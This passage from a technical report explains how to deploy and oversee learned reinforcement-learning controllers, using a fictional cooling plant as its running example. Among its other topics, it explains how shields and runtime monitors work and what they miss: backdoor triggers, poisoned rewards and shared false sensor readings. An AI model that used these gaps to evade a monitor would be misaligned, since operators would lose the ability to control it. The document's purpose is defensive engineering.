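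Proving what happens after an action requires a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Atari Pong tree never loses, because they had no equations for the game. They wrote equations for the simplified version, checked the tree against them, and found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. After adding one branch to correct this, they proved that the new tree never loses. At the plant, proving that no room will overheat would also require a model of the building.

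The original network did not make that mistake, so an imitation can introduce faults of its own, and a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network. If the plant runs the network and uses a tree only to explain it, a tree that matches 99% of decisions will give a different action from the network's about three times a day. Running the tree itself avoids this problem.

High returns also did not guarantee good control. The cart-and-pole tree and its network both earned perfect scores by keeping the pole above a certain height, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at its target. Bastani and colleagues got a stable tree by training it to imitate a conventional model-based controller.

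### Policies readable by design

An engineer can also train a readable policy from the start. Saulières counts 54 works that do this and 34 that build surrogates, half of which use decision trees. Of the 54, 20 are on hierarchical policies, where a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones. Eight of those 20 did not aim at interpretability, and a hierarchy is only partly readable if its low-level policies are neural networks.

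The benefit is that the explanation is the policy, so the two cannot differ. The loss in performance is harder to establish because recent comparisons are scarce. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. On the cart-pole task, the directly trained tree scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER's tree achieved the full score. This suggests that the difficulty was in finding a good tree, since one with three nodes existed. The 4% loss on HalfCheetah is better evidence of the performance lost by using a tree on a harder task, but it comes from one tree and one network.

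A policy can be designed to provide some explanations without being readable as a whole. MacGlashan and colleagues tested their version of reward decomposition on eight simulated tasks. A simple version performed clearly worse than ordinary SAC. After two changes to the training, it did slightly better than SAC on average, although its results varied more. Learning separate Q-values for each part of the reward would therefore have little downside for the plant.

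*Interpretable by Design* (2025) criticises explanation after training for trying to extract information from networks not designed to provide it. It proposes separate modules for answering particular questions about what the agent has learned. These modules rely on a learned model of the environment, so using them sacrifices some of the simplicity of model-free learning.

### Planning inside a model-free agent

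Some researchers look for explanations in the network's internal activity. Their results suggest that a model-free agent can do more than react to its current input. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million transitions. Its network has a memory laid out like the board and updates that memory three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the memory at each square the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the information came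 from the network's own calculations.

Together, the predictions form a plan of the agent's route. The plan became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. In some examples, the agent appeared to build a direct route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one.

To test whether the plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's memory to represent a longer route than necessary. The agent then walked the longer route in 90% to 99% of tests and pushed a box along a longer route in 56% to 81%, depending on the layer they altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34%. This is strong evidence that the agent uses its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it comes mainly from individual examples.

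Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found that 59 of its 96 internal channels store planned movements. For example, activity at one square in a "push right" channel means a box there will move right. The network's weights extend each path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it.

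When the researchers deleted the stored information in those 59 channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They also used their understanding to improve the agent by strengthening the weights that extend paths. The network then solved a board of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, but they found similar mechanisms in four other trained networks.

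"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learns, but the trained network may still contain part of a model. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path-extending weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Naderi and colleagues make a similar claim about Crafter, but their evidence is weaker because a critic could learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together are valuable without predicting what happens next.

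These findings may not apply to the cooling plant. Sokoban has fixed rules and a fully visible board, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one other game and in another type of network, but leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. If the plant's policy contained a forecast of the afternoon's temperatures, a probe might show it to the operator. The engineer could test for such a forecast by training probes to predict later thermometer readings from the network's activity, and comparing their accuracy with that of probes that see only the current readings.

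## Testing whether explanations help operators

An explanation can fail an operator by misdescribing the policy, or by being accurate but unhelpful. Each failure needs its own test, because people can easily understand an explanation that is false.

### Checking explanations against the policy

Researchers often use saliency maps to make claims about what an agent is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

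Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents trained to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. Saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce images the game would never show. The researchers instead changed the game itself, for example by moving an object, and checked whether the saliency map changed as each explanation predicted.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The researchers tested the popular claim that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel ended up. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel.

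In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, suggesting that the agent used it to navigate. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's return by different amounts, usually because it died early, yet the highlighting barely changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how much a wrong score would reduce its return. The third proposed explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted them.

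The experiments covered only one type of agent and two games, so they don't show that every saliency map misleads. But they show that an engineer can check an explanation with little effort. At the cooling plant, a counterfactual edit would be enough. If an explanation attributes an action to a high electrical load, the engineer can lower that reading and see whether the action changes.

Researchers also turn such checks into scores. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to remove the features or states that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall counts as evidence that the explanation is more faithful. Removing the same number of uncritical features should make little difference.

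An explanation's faithfulness score depends on how the tester sets up the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which covers machine learning in general, traces disagreements between criteria to three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one and how to combine the results. Suppose that removing the reading named in one explanation changes 20 of the plant's decisions at a cost of $1 each, while removing the reading named in another changes 5 decisions at $10 each. The first explanation scores higher if the tester counts changed decisions, but the second scores higher if the tester adds up the cost, which is $50 against $20. Total cost is the better measure for an operator who worries about expensive mistakes.

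Some explanations have large measured errors. *xSRL* (2024) explains agents that have extra safety controls, and reports how closely its explanations match the agents' own estimates of risk. The lowest normalised error among these agents was 33.2%, which is too large for an operator to tell whether a risk is just below or just above a limit.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) replaces the human judge with a language model. The language model is given an explanation of a policy for the game Crafter, then predicts what the policy will do in a state it has not seen. This is quick and needs no volunteers, but a language model trained on text about Crafter may predict sensible moves without the explanation. A fair test has to compare its predictions with and without the explanation. Even good results would not show that a person could use the explanation.

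### What 95% agreement can hide

The obvious score for a surrogate policy, how often it chooses the same action as the network, can be high even if the surrogate is always wrong in uncommon conditions. Suppose the plant's network uses one ordinary setting for 95% of its decisions and switches to colder water on hot afternoons, which account for the other 5% (5,256 decisions, or 438 hours, a year). A single-leaf tree that always gives the ordinary setting would agree with the network 95% of the time and be wrong on every hot afternoon.

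Weighting each decision by the cost of a mistake, as VIPER does, exposes the problem. With the earlier weights of 2 for a mild night and 80 for a hot afternoon, the single-leaf tree's agreement is

(95 × 2) / (95 × 2 + 5 × 80) = 190/590 = 32%

The engineer should also report agreement separately for each kind of weather. If the tree matches the network in all 300 of 300 independent hot-afternoon decisions, the true rate of disagreement there is below 1%, at 95% confidence. A random sample would need about 6,000 decisions to include that many from hot afternoons. Decisions five minutes apart are nearly identical, so the 300 should come from as many different days as possible.

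A study can show that people understand a surrogate without showing that the surrogate matches the policy it explains. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants looked at a decision tree and inferred its action in situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers chose the tree partly because it outperformed the original policy, so the two must sometimes act differently. But they counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, so a participant with a perfect score could still be wrong about the policy.

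### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested how well people could identify an agent's goal, which is closer to what an operator has to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The agents' goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and then the ghosts, to survive as long as possible, and to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a game position with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals that agent was pursuing.

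The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. They also rated their understanding of each method from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
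| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

No group worked without explanations. However, every position appeared equally often with each of the four agents, so participants could not infer the goal from the position alone. The 25% expected from guessing is therefore a reasonable substitute for a group without explanations.

The forecasts were less useful than their average suggests. Participants identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. On the other three goals, they were right about 30% of the time. Every reward at the plant is negative, so the sign would not help an operator identify the goal. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants evidently had their own ideas about which parts of the screen would matter for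 each goal, and these did not match what influenced the networks.

Participants' ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing a method. They rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions almost as highly as that of the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The forecasts came second for accuracy but last for self-rated understanding. Ratings of how easy it was to identify the goal were no better as a guide.

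Participants were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about next-action descriptions, but only about 28% of those answers were right, and only 20.8% of the very confident ones. Confidence predicted accuracy better with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers, but only to 60.3% for "very confident" ones.

The two most successful methods came from Towers's own earlier research, so an independent replication would be valuable. A video also shows how the agent behaves, which is more direct evidence of its goal than a picture or a sentence about one move. This may be a reason to show operators more recordings and fewer diagrams.

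### Useful explanations and empty ones

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles to test whether any explanation seems better than none, even if it contains no information. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended the best move after a mistake, and then tried up to five more without help. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested what people can do with an explanation and did not involve explaining a learned policy.

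One group received only the recommended moves. A second also received empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received explanations they could act on, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Faster play and fewer mistakes raised the score. For example, two moves in 30 seconds earned about 0.129.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
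| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the empty group (p = 0.024). It also scored higher than the group with no explanations, but not significantly. The survey showed no significant differences in satisfaction or in how much participants thought the assistant's messages explained, so a survey alone would not have revealed the advantage of the actionable explanations over the empty ones. The practice scores would also have been misleading, because the empty group did best while the assistant was still helping.

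The result is only suggestive. Shymanski and colleagues discarded unfinished attempts and those with very many mistakes, which left 208 of the 371 test attempts from 70 people. If one kind of explanation led more people to give up, removing those attempts could distort the comparison. The ratings also didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't prove people found the explanations equally good.

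Explanations that people rate highly can also improve their performance. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that participants answered more prediction questions correctly with its explanations than with a baseline method, and also rated its explanations more highly. But researchers cannot tell from ratings alone whether a new explanation improves performance, and they still rely on them. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, takes high ratings for understanding and satisfaction as a sign that participants found its explanations highly effective.

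Most research on explainable reinforcement learning does not involve users. Saulières counts 55 user studies among 238 papers, or 23%. Towers and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 16 among 74, or 22%. An operator choosing an explanation tool will therefore usually find no evidence that it has helped anyone.

### Whether trained professionals do better

Most participants in these studies were members of the public with a few minutes' training, and the studies used games rather than real plants. A trained operator knows the equipment, has a reason to concentrate and could spend months getting used to one kind of explanation, so a reward forecast might be much more useful to an operator than it was to Towers's participants. But an operator also has to connect a decision at 2 a.m. with its effect at 2 p.m., which is harder than noticing that an agent in a game is chasing ghosts.

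Studies of intensive-care doctors give some idea of how expertise matters. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some cases came with advice from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system, and others with the same advice plus an explanation.

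The advice alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the advice with an explanation shifted it by 85, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors. The explanations were basic, listing five measurements that helped to place the patient in a group of similar patients, and some doctors found them medically implausible. The study also measured influence instead of accuracy, because nobody knows the right dose in these cases. An explanation that made doctors reject bad advice and accept good advice might not change the average shift.

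Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, addressed that problem by including deliberately unsafe advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two. The researchers invented the advice, along with realistic explanations such as differences in Q-values and influential training examples.

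The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The half of the doctors whose eye-tracking worked looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not look at the explanations significantly more.

Every doctor had access to the explanations, so the study cannot show how many errors the explanations prevented. The doctors had also examined the patient and chosen their own doses before seeing the advice, which may have protected them. Plant operators could likewise decide what they would do before looking at the policy's choice, at least in unusual conditions.

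### A test for the plant's operators

An operating team can measure whether an explanation helps by asking operators to predict what the policy will do. The engineer picks 30 situations from the logs, half of them from hot days or periods with sensor faults, and runs the policy on each. Operators then pick which of four settings the policy chose. Each setting should be the right answer about equally often, because otherwise an operator could score well by always picking the most common one, as the single-leaf tree did.

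Operators see a third of the situations with no explanation, a third with an empty one ("this setting has the highest estimated value") and a third with the real one, with the name of the chosen setting removed. The engineer rotates these so that every situation appears in all three forms across the team. Eight operators would give 240 answers, or 80 for each form. Eighty answers per form is roughly enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80%, but detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350. These are minimum numbers because answers from the same person are related.

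A second round a week later, without explanations, would show whether operators had learned anything about the policy that they could use on their own. If the engineer can train another policy that doesn't account for chiller wear, operators can also try to tell from the explanations which policy does.

Some situations should include a bad decision, such as one caused by a false thermometer reading, and the operators should say whether they would override each decision. The engineer needs to count both the bad and the good decisions they override, because an operator who overrides everything would catch every fault. Operators should work within the five minutes they would have on shift and state their confidence in each answer, so that the engineer can see how often they are confident but wrong.

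The team should agree on the pass mark before the test. A sensible rule is that the real explanation must lead to more accurate answers than the empty one, on hot days as well as overall, without increasing the number of confident mistakes. If the explanation fails, the engineer can still use it to look for faults in the policy, but it should not be shown to operators.

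## Releasing and monitoring a policy in service

Once a policy has passed its attack tests and operator tests, the safest way to introduce it to real equipment is in stages, with the owner setting a pass mark for each stage in advance.

| Stage | What controls the plant | What the stage can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | The old controller, in the past | An estimate of the new policy's cost | The effects of untried settings |
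| Parallel running | The old controller | Faulty data links, forbidden proposals | The consequences of the policy's actions |
| Limited authority | The policy, within narrow limits | Real savings and side effects | Behaviour outside those limits |
| Full authority | The policy, with a fallback controller | Performance across the seasons | Rare faults and deliberate attacks |

### Evaluating the policy on logged data

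Off-policy evaluation uses one controller's records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Gazi and colleagues describe three common approaches.

The first, importance sampling, gives more weight to the logged runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For n runs with returns Gᵢ, it calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

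The estimate is right on average if the engineer knows the old controller's action probabilities and that controller sometimes took every action the new policy might take. But its variance grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose the cooling plant's old controller chose between two settings at random for three years, and the new policy always picks the first. An hour contains 12 decisions, so a logged hour matches the new policy with probability 1/2¹², or 1 in 4,096. Only about six of the log's 26,280 hours would match, and each would get a weight of 4,096.

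A new policy is easier to evaluate if it resembles the old one. If the new policy picks the two settings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, each extra decision in a run reduces the effective number of runs by about 4%. Three years of logs contain about 3,150 runs of 100 decisions, which would be equivalent to about 60 unweighted runs. If the same logs were divided into 1,095 day-long runs, they would be equivalent to less than one unweighted run.

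The plant's actual logs are even less suitable, because no weighting can evaluate the 231 settings that the old controller never used.

The second approach, the direct method, fits a model or Q-function to the logs and uses its predictions for the new policy. Its estimates have less variance, but any error in the predictions carries over into them. The third approach, doubly robust estimation, adds a weighted correction to the direct method. Suppose the model predicts a cost of $3.60 for a setting that the old controller chose at random in 10% of similar intervals, and that the actual cost in those intervals averaged $3.90. Each of those records has a weight of 10, so the average correction is 0.1 × 10 × $0.30 = $0.30, and the estimate rises to $3.90. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the action probabilities are right.

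All three methods rely on the recorded costs being correct. A forged meter reading that corrupted the training would therefore also make the policy look good in this evaluation, unless the engineer takes the costs from a second meter.

A model can also predict the logs well and still be useless for choosing actions. In the commercial cooling trials, Mankowitz and colleagues found that the predictions of early models often did not depend on the proposed settings, because the old controller had rarely varied them. They therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on the physics of the equipment. For example, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. A test changed the number of chillers in a recorded state and compared the model's predicted change in energy with the expected change. The average error on these tests became the main factor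 in whether they released a new model. An owner without a simulator can run the same kind of test.

### Running in parallel, then with limited authority

In parallel running, the policy receives live readings and records the settings it would choose while the old controller runs the plant. Four weeks would produce 8,064 proposals. This record can reveal sensor readings that are late or in the wrong units, and proposals that break a limit.

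Comparing the two controllers can also show that a limit is wrong. Mankowitz and colleagues compared them regularly during their trials and several times found the rule-based controller using settings that their agent's constraints prohibited. They then worked with Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, to relax those constraints.

Parallel running can't show what the policy's own actions would lead to. If the policy would have chilled the water tank at 2 a.m. but the old controller did not, then at 2 p.m. the policy receives readings from a warm tank, a situation it would have avoided. Close agreement with the old controller is also a poor criterion for approving the policy, because a policy that always agreed would produce no savings.

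The next step is to give the policy a small amount of control. The plant's engineer could let it change at most one setpoint by one level from the conventional controller's choice, which leaves it at most 11 of the 243 actions. The first trials could take place in mild weather, with the engineer on site.

#### A satellite controller

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues describe a cautious release of this kind in space in *LeLaR* (2025). Their policy turns InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, by changing the speed of three internal wheels. They trained it with a variant of PPO, a model-free method, though in a simulator they had calibrated against the satellite.

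The first test in orbit took place on 30 October 2025, during a single pass of about nine minutes over the ground station. The team capped the wheels' speed and acceleration, and relaxed both caps soon afterwards. Later they allowed unsupervised runs of up to 15 minutes.

Such limits can cause problems if the policy did not train with them. A separate monitor would switch the policy off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second, but the first version had trained without any limit on rotation. The team therefore trained it for another billion simulated steps, with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees a second. The penalty starts at half the cut-off speed, so training discourages fast rotation well before the monitor would switch the policy off.

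The team then compared this version with the satellite's standard controller in two series of turns. A turn succeeded if the satellite stayed within 1 degree of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| Series | Learned policy | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly identical turns | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In the first series, the learned policy took an average of 66 seconds to settle, about twice as long as in simulation. The real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a delay the simulator did not reproduce. The policy still reached its target every time, which is good evidence that it could work despite some errors in the simulator.

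The comparison with the standard controller is less informative. The mission's strictest accuracy requirement was only 17 degrees, so nobody had tuned that controller for precision. The team also calculated the satellite's orientation from gyroscope readings alone, so the results do not show its absolute pointing accuracy.

### Measuring savings on live plants

In the commercial cooling trials, a learned policy controlled the plant for whole days. The agent was model-free because it learned from past operation how much energy would be used after each combination of settings, without modelling how the plant's state changed. However, it predicted energy use only 15 minutes ahead, and fixed rules chose the number of chillers. It also learned from measured energy use over those 15 minutes, which avoided bootstrapping, one part of the deadly triad. The trials are therefore weaker evidence for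 agents that have to plan over a whole day.

Mankowitz and colleagues alternated between the agent and the rule-based controller each day for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent saved 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary site. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

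The fictional plant would need a longer gap between controllers. Two hours is reasonable for an agent that looks 15 minutes ahead, but if one controller chilled the tank overnight, the other's costs would be lower the next day. The owner could instead alternate the controllers weekly and discard the data from the first day of each week.

A trial must also be long enough to measure the expected saving. Suppose energy use on comparable days varies independently with a standard deviation of 10%. With 45 days for each controller, the standard error of the difference in mean energy use is about 2 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a saving of 9% clearly, but not one of 2%.

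The team retrained the agent every day, so each version controlled the building for a day at most. The savings in the trials therefore show that the process of training, tests and limits worked on average over three months, but not how any one version would have performed over a year.

### Shields, monitors and fallback controllers

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that breaks a rule. A runtime monitor tracks the system itself and switches control to a trusted conventional controller, called the fallback controller, when a reading goes outside its limits.

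The most dependable shields use rules about the action alone. On the German heating network described earlier, Lademann and colleagues report that a rule stopped the policy from switching off a heat and power unit until it had run for three hours. Checking this rule requires only a clock and the unit's current status. The cooling agent could consider only combinations of settings that satisfied 59 rules of this type.

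Limits on future temperatures require a prediction. The cooling agent used an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, and accepted an action only if

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the networks predict that a room will reach 24.6 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and the limit is 25 °C. The shield adds α standard deviations to the average, so it accepts the action when α = 1 (24.9 °C) and rejects it when α = 2 (25.2 °C). A large spread between the predictions indicates a situation with little data, but the spread may not reveal poisoning, since networks trained on the same forged log can all make the same wrong prediction.

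A shield can also be a learned policy. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, searched simulations for states that led to failures and trained a detector to recognise them. When the detector raises an alarm, a second policy takes over. They reported success rates of 82.6% to 100% across 20 policies, for tasks that included walking robots and an F-16 fighter jet. The second policy's training reward came partly from the detector, so that policy could learn to reach states that the detector wrongly classifies as safe. Where a reliable conventional controller exists, it is a better backup.

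#### Handing over in time

A fallback must be safe in the state where it takes over. On the InnoCube satellite, a monitor called the Safety Cage switches off the learned policy and sends no further commands. This is safe because the satellite's solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. If a cooling plant did nothing in a heatwave, the building would overheat, so the plant needs a working controller as its fallback.

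The monitor also has to hand over control early enough for the conventional controller to keep the temperature within its limit. Suppose a room can warm by 0.5 °C every five minutes, the monitor checks it every five minutes, and the conventional controller needs 20 minutes to stop the rise. If the temperature crosses the handover threshold just after a check, it could rise another 2.5 °C before the controller stops it, so the threshold must be at least 2.5 °C below the limit.

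The Safety Cage never intervened in orbit, which is reassuring about the policy but means the handover was not tested there. The plant's owner should rehearse a handover regularly, starting on mild days. These rehearsals also keep the operators familiar with the conventional controller.

#### What shields and monitors miss

A shield or monitor enforces only the limits specified for it. On the heating network, the rule-based controller took over in production mode if the middle of the buffer tank fell below 45 °C. The target at the top of the tank was 70 °C, so the policy could fall well short of it without triggering a handover. The fallback could prevent a serious loss of heat but not ensure good control.

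A shield is also vulnerable to false readings. If it shares a thermometer with the policy and that thermometer reads 2 °C too low, both use the wrong temperature. Critical limits therefore need their own sensors. Actions that are acceptable individually can also add up to slow damage that goes unnoticed, so the monitor at the plant should count chiller starts over a week as well as check individual commands.

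A shield cannot detect a backdoor either. If a trigger makes the policy choose the most expensive permitted setting, the shield will allow it. But the shield limits the damage even if nobody has found the trigger, so it is a useful addition to the search methods described earlier.

Engineers can catch some sensor faults by comparing readings that should agree. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it should have nearly the same temperature as the water in the shared supply pipe. Mankowitz and colleagues plotted these two readings against each other and found drift in the sensors and a sudden jump when technicians recalibrated them. The plant should raise an alarm for both, because recalibrating a sensor also changes the policy's input.

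### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
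|---|---|
| 13 satellite turns | 21% |
| 30 heatwave days | 9.5% |
| 45 days of a live trial | 6.4% |
| 3,000 simulated days | 0.1% |

The trials must be independent. At the plant, 3,000 decisions take ten and a half days, and the weather may be the same throughout, so a day is a more sensible trial than a decision. But 3,000 days is more than eight years. Even then, a failure rate of 0.1% a day would allow one failure every 2.7 years. A simulator can produce the days much faster, but the limit then applies only to the simulated plant.

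The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 1% of the 3,000 days fell in heatwaves, the test included only 30 heatwave days, and the policy could still fail on up to 9.5% of such days. The engineer should therefore calculate a separate limit for each condition that matters.

Random trials can miss failures that an attacker would search for. In the F-16 simulation, Xiong and colleagues found failures in 0.01% of trials when they altered the aircraft's state at random, and in 2.60% when an optimiser searched for harmful changes. With a failure rate of 0.01%, 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of producing no failures. Successful trials are even less informative about a backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

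### Whether a released policy should keep learning

In June 2026 Behdin and colleagues argued that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward. They give four reasons why its environment will change: its own actions alter the system, outside conditions shift, the owner's goals change, and situations arise that training did not cover. They also argue that most real environments are too complex for any fixed policy the agent can represent to remain the best one. They conclude that an agent that can still measure its performance but does not learn from it will have a worse policy than necessary.

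In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching system that updates its value estimates as drivers complete trips. Sending a driver across a city changes which drivers are available for the next passengers, so the system's decisions change the problem it has to solve. Lyft's researchers tested the system by switching repeatedly between it and the old one before introducing it everywhere. They reported more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

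The main objection to learning in service is that it exposes the agent to poisoned data again. An attacker who missed the original training can still tamper with a meter, and tenants can submit false comfort votes every day. In the two-action example from the discussion of poisoning, two false rewards made an agent prefer the worse action for about 140 decisions. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that the owner can trust, but an attacker will try to make false rewards look trustworthy.

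A policy that keeps learning in service also needs to be tested again after it changes. If 3,000 trials put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of Monday's policy, they do not establish the same bound for Tuesday's, although the change may be harmless. Similarly, a certificate for the old weights may not hold for the new ones, and operators who learned to predict the old policy may not be able to predict the new one.

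Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is also unsafe, because it will either deteriorate as conditions change or need people to intervene. They recommend continual testing and a fallback policy. The problems with a fixed policy are a good reason to monitor it and replace it when necessary, but they do not show that unsupervised updates are safer. A person who checks each new version might catch poisoned data. Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to do it, so the practical disagreement is largely about who approves an update.

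It is better for the plant to keep the policy in service fixed while a copy learns from new records. The engineer checks those records, repeats the tests on the copy, and runs it in parallel before releasing it. The old version remains available in case the new one performs badly. This is slower than learning after every decision, but a condenser takes months to foul, so the delay matters little. After a sudden change, such as a new chiller, the conventional controller should take over until a new policy is ready.

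Data from a learning policy are also harder to analyse, because standard confidence intervals usually assume independent records and a learning agent's later actions depend on its earlier results. Gazi and colleagues explain that this dependence extends across users when one agent learns from many of them, because each user's results affect the actions others receive. If ten buildings shared one learning agent, a faulty meter in one could change the settings in all ten, so the owner could not treat them as ten independent trials.

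A developer can make part of the release decision before training starts by preparing a safety case for the training run as well as for the finished policy. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Preparing one for the training run makes sense when the agent can affect outside systems while it learns, such as a cooling agent that explores on a live plant.

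### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety controller for a city's heating network could fall into this category, but a cooling controller for one office building probably would not. Articles 13 to 15 cover many concerns an operator would have anyway.

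| Article | Main requirements | Possible evidence for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Instructions must explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and help users interpret its output | The weather and sensor faults that the tests covered, with results for each |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to monitor the system, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely | Results of operator tests and handover rehearsals |
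| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must perform consistently and withstand faults, with measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial inputs where appropriate | Data provenance, attack tests and a working fallback |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no maximum failure rate, so a developer must justify a figure such as 0.1% for the intended use. It also requires developers of systems that learn after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. Under Article 43, a learning system can change without a new conformity assessment (the official check before sale or use) if the developer specified those changes in the original assessment. A general promise that the policy will improve with experience is unlikely to be specific enough.

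These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including the utilities above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.
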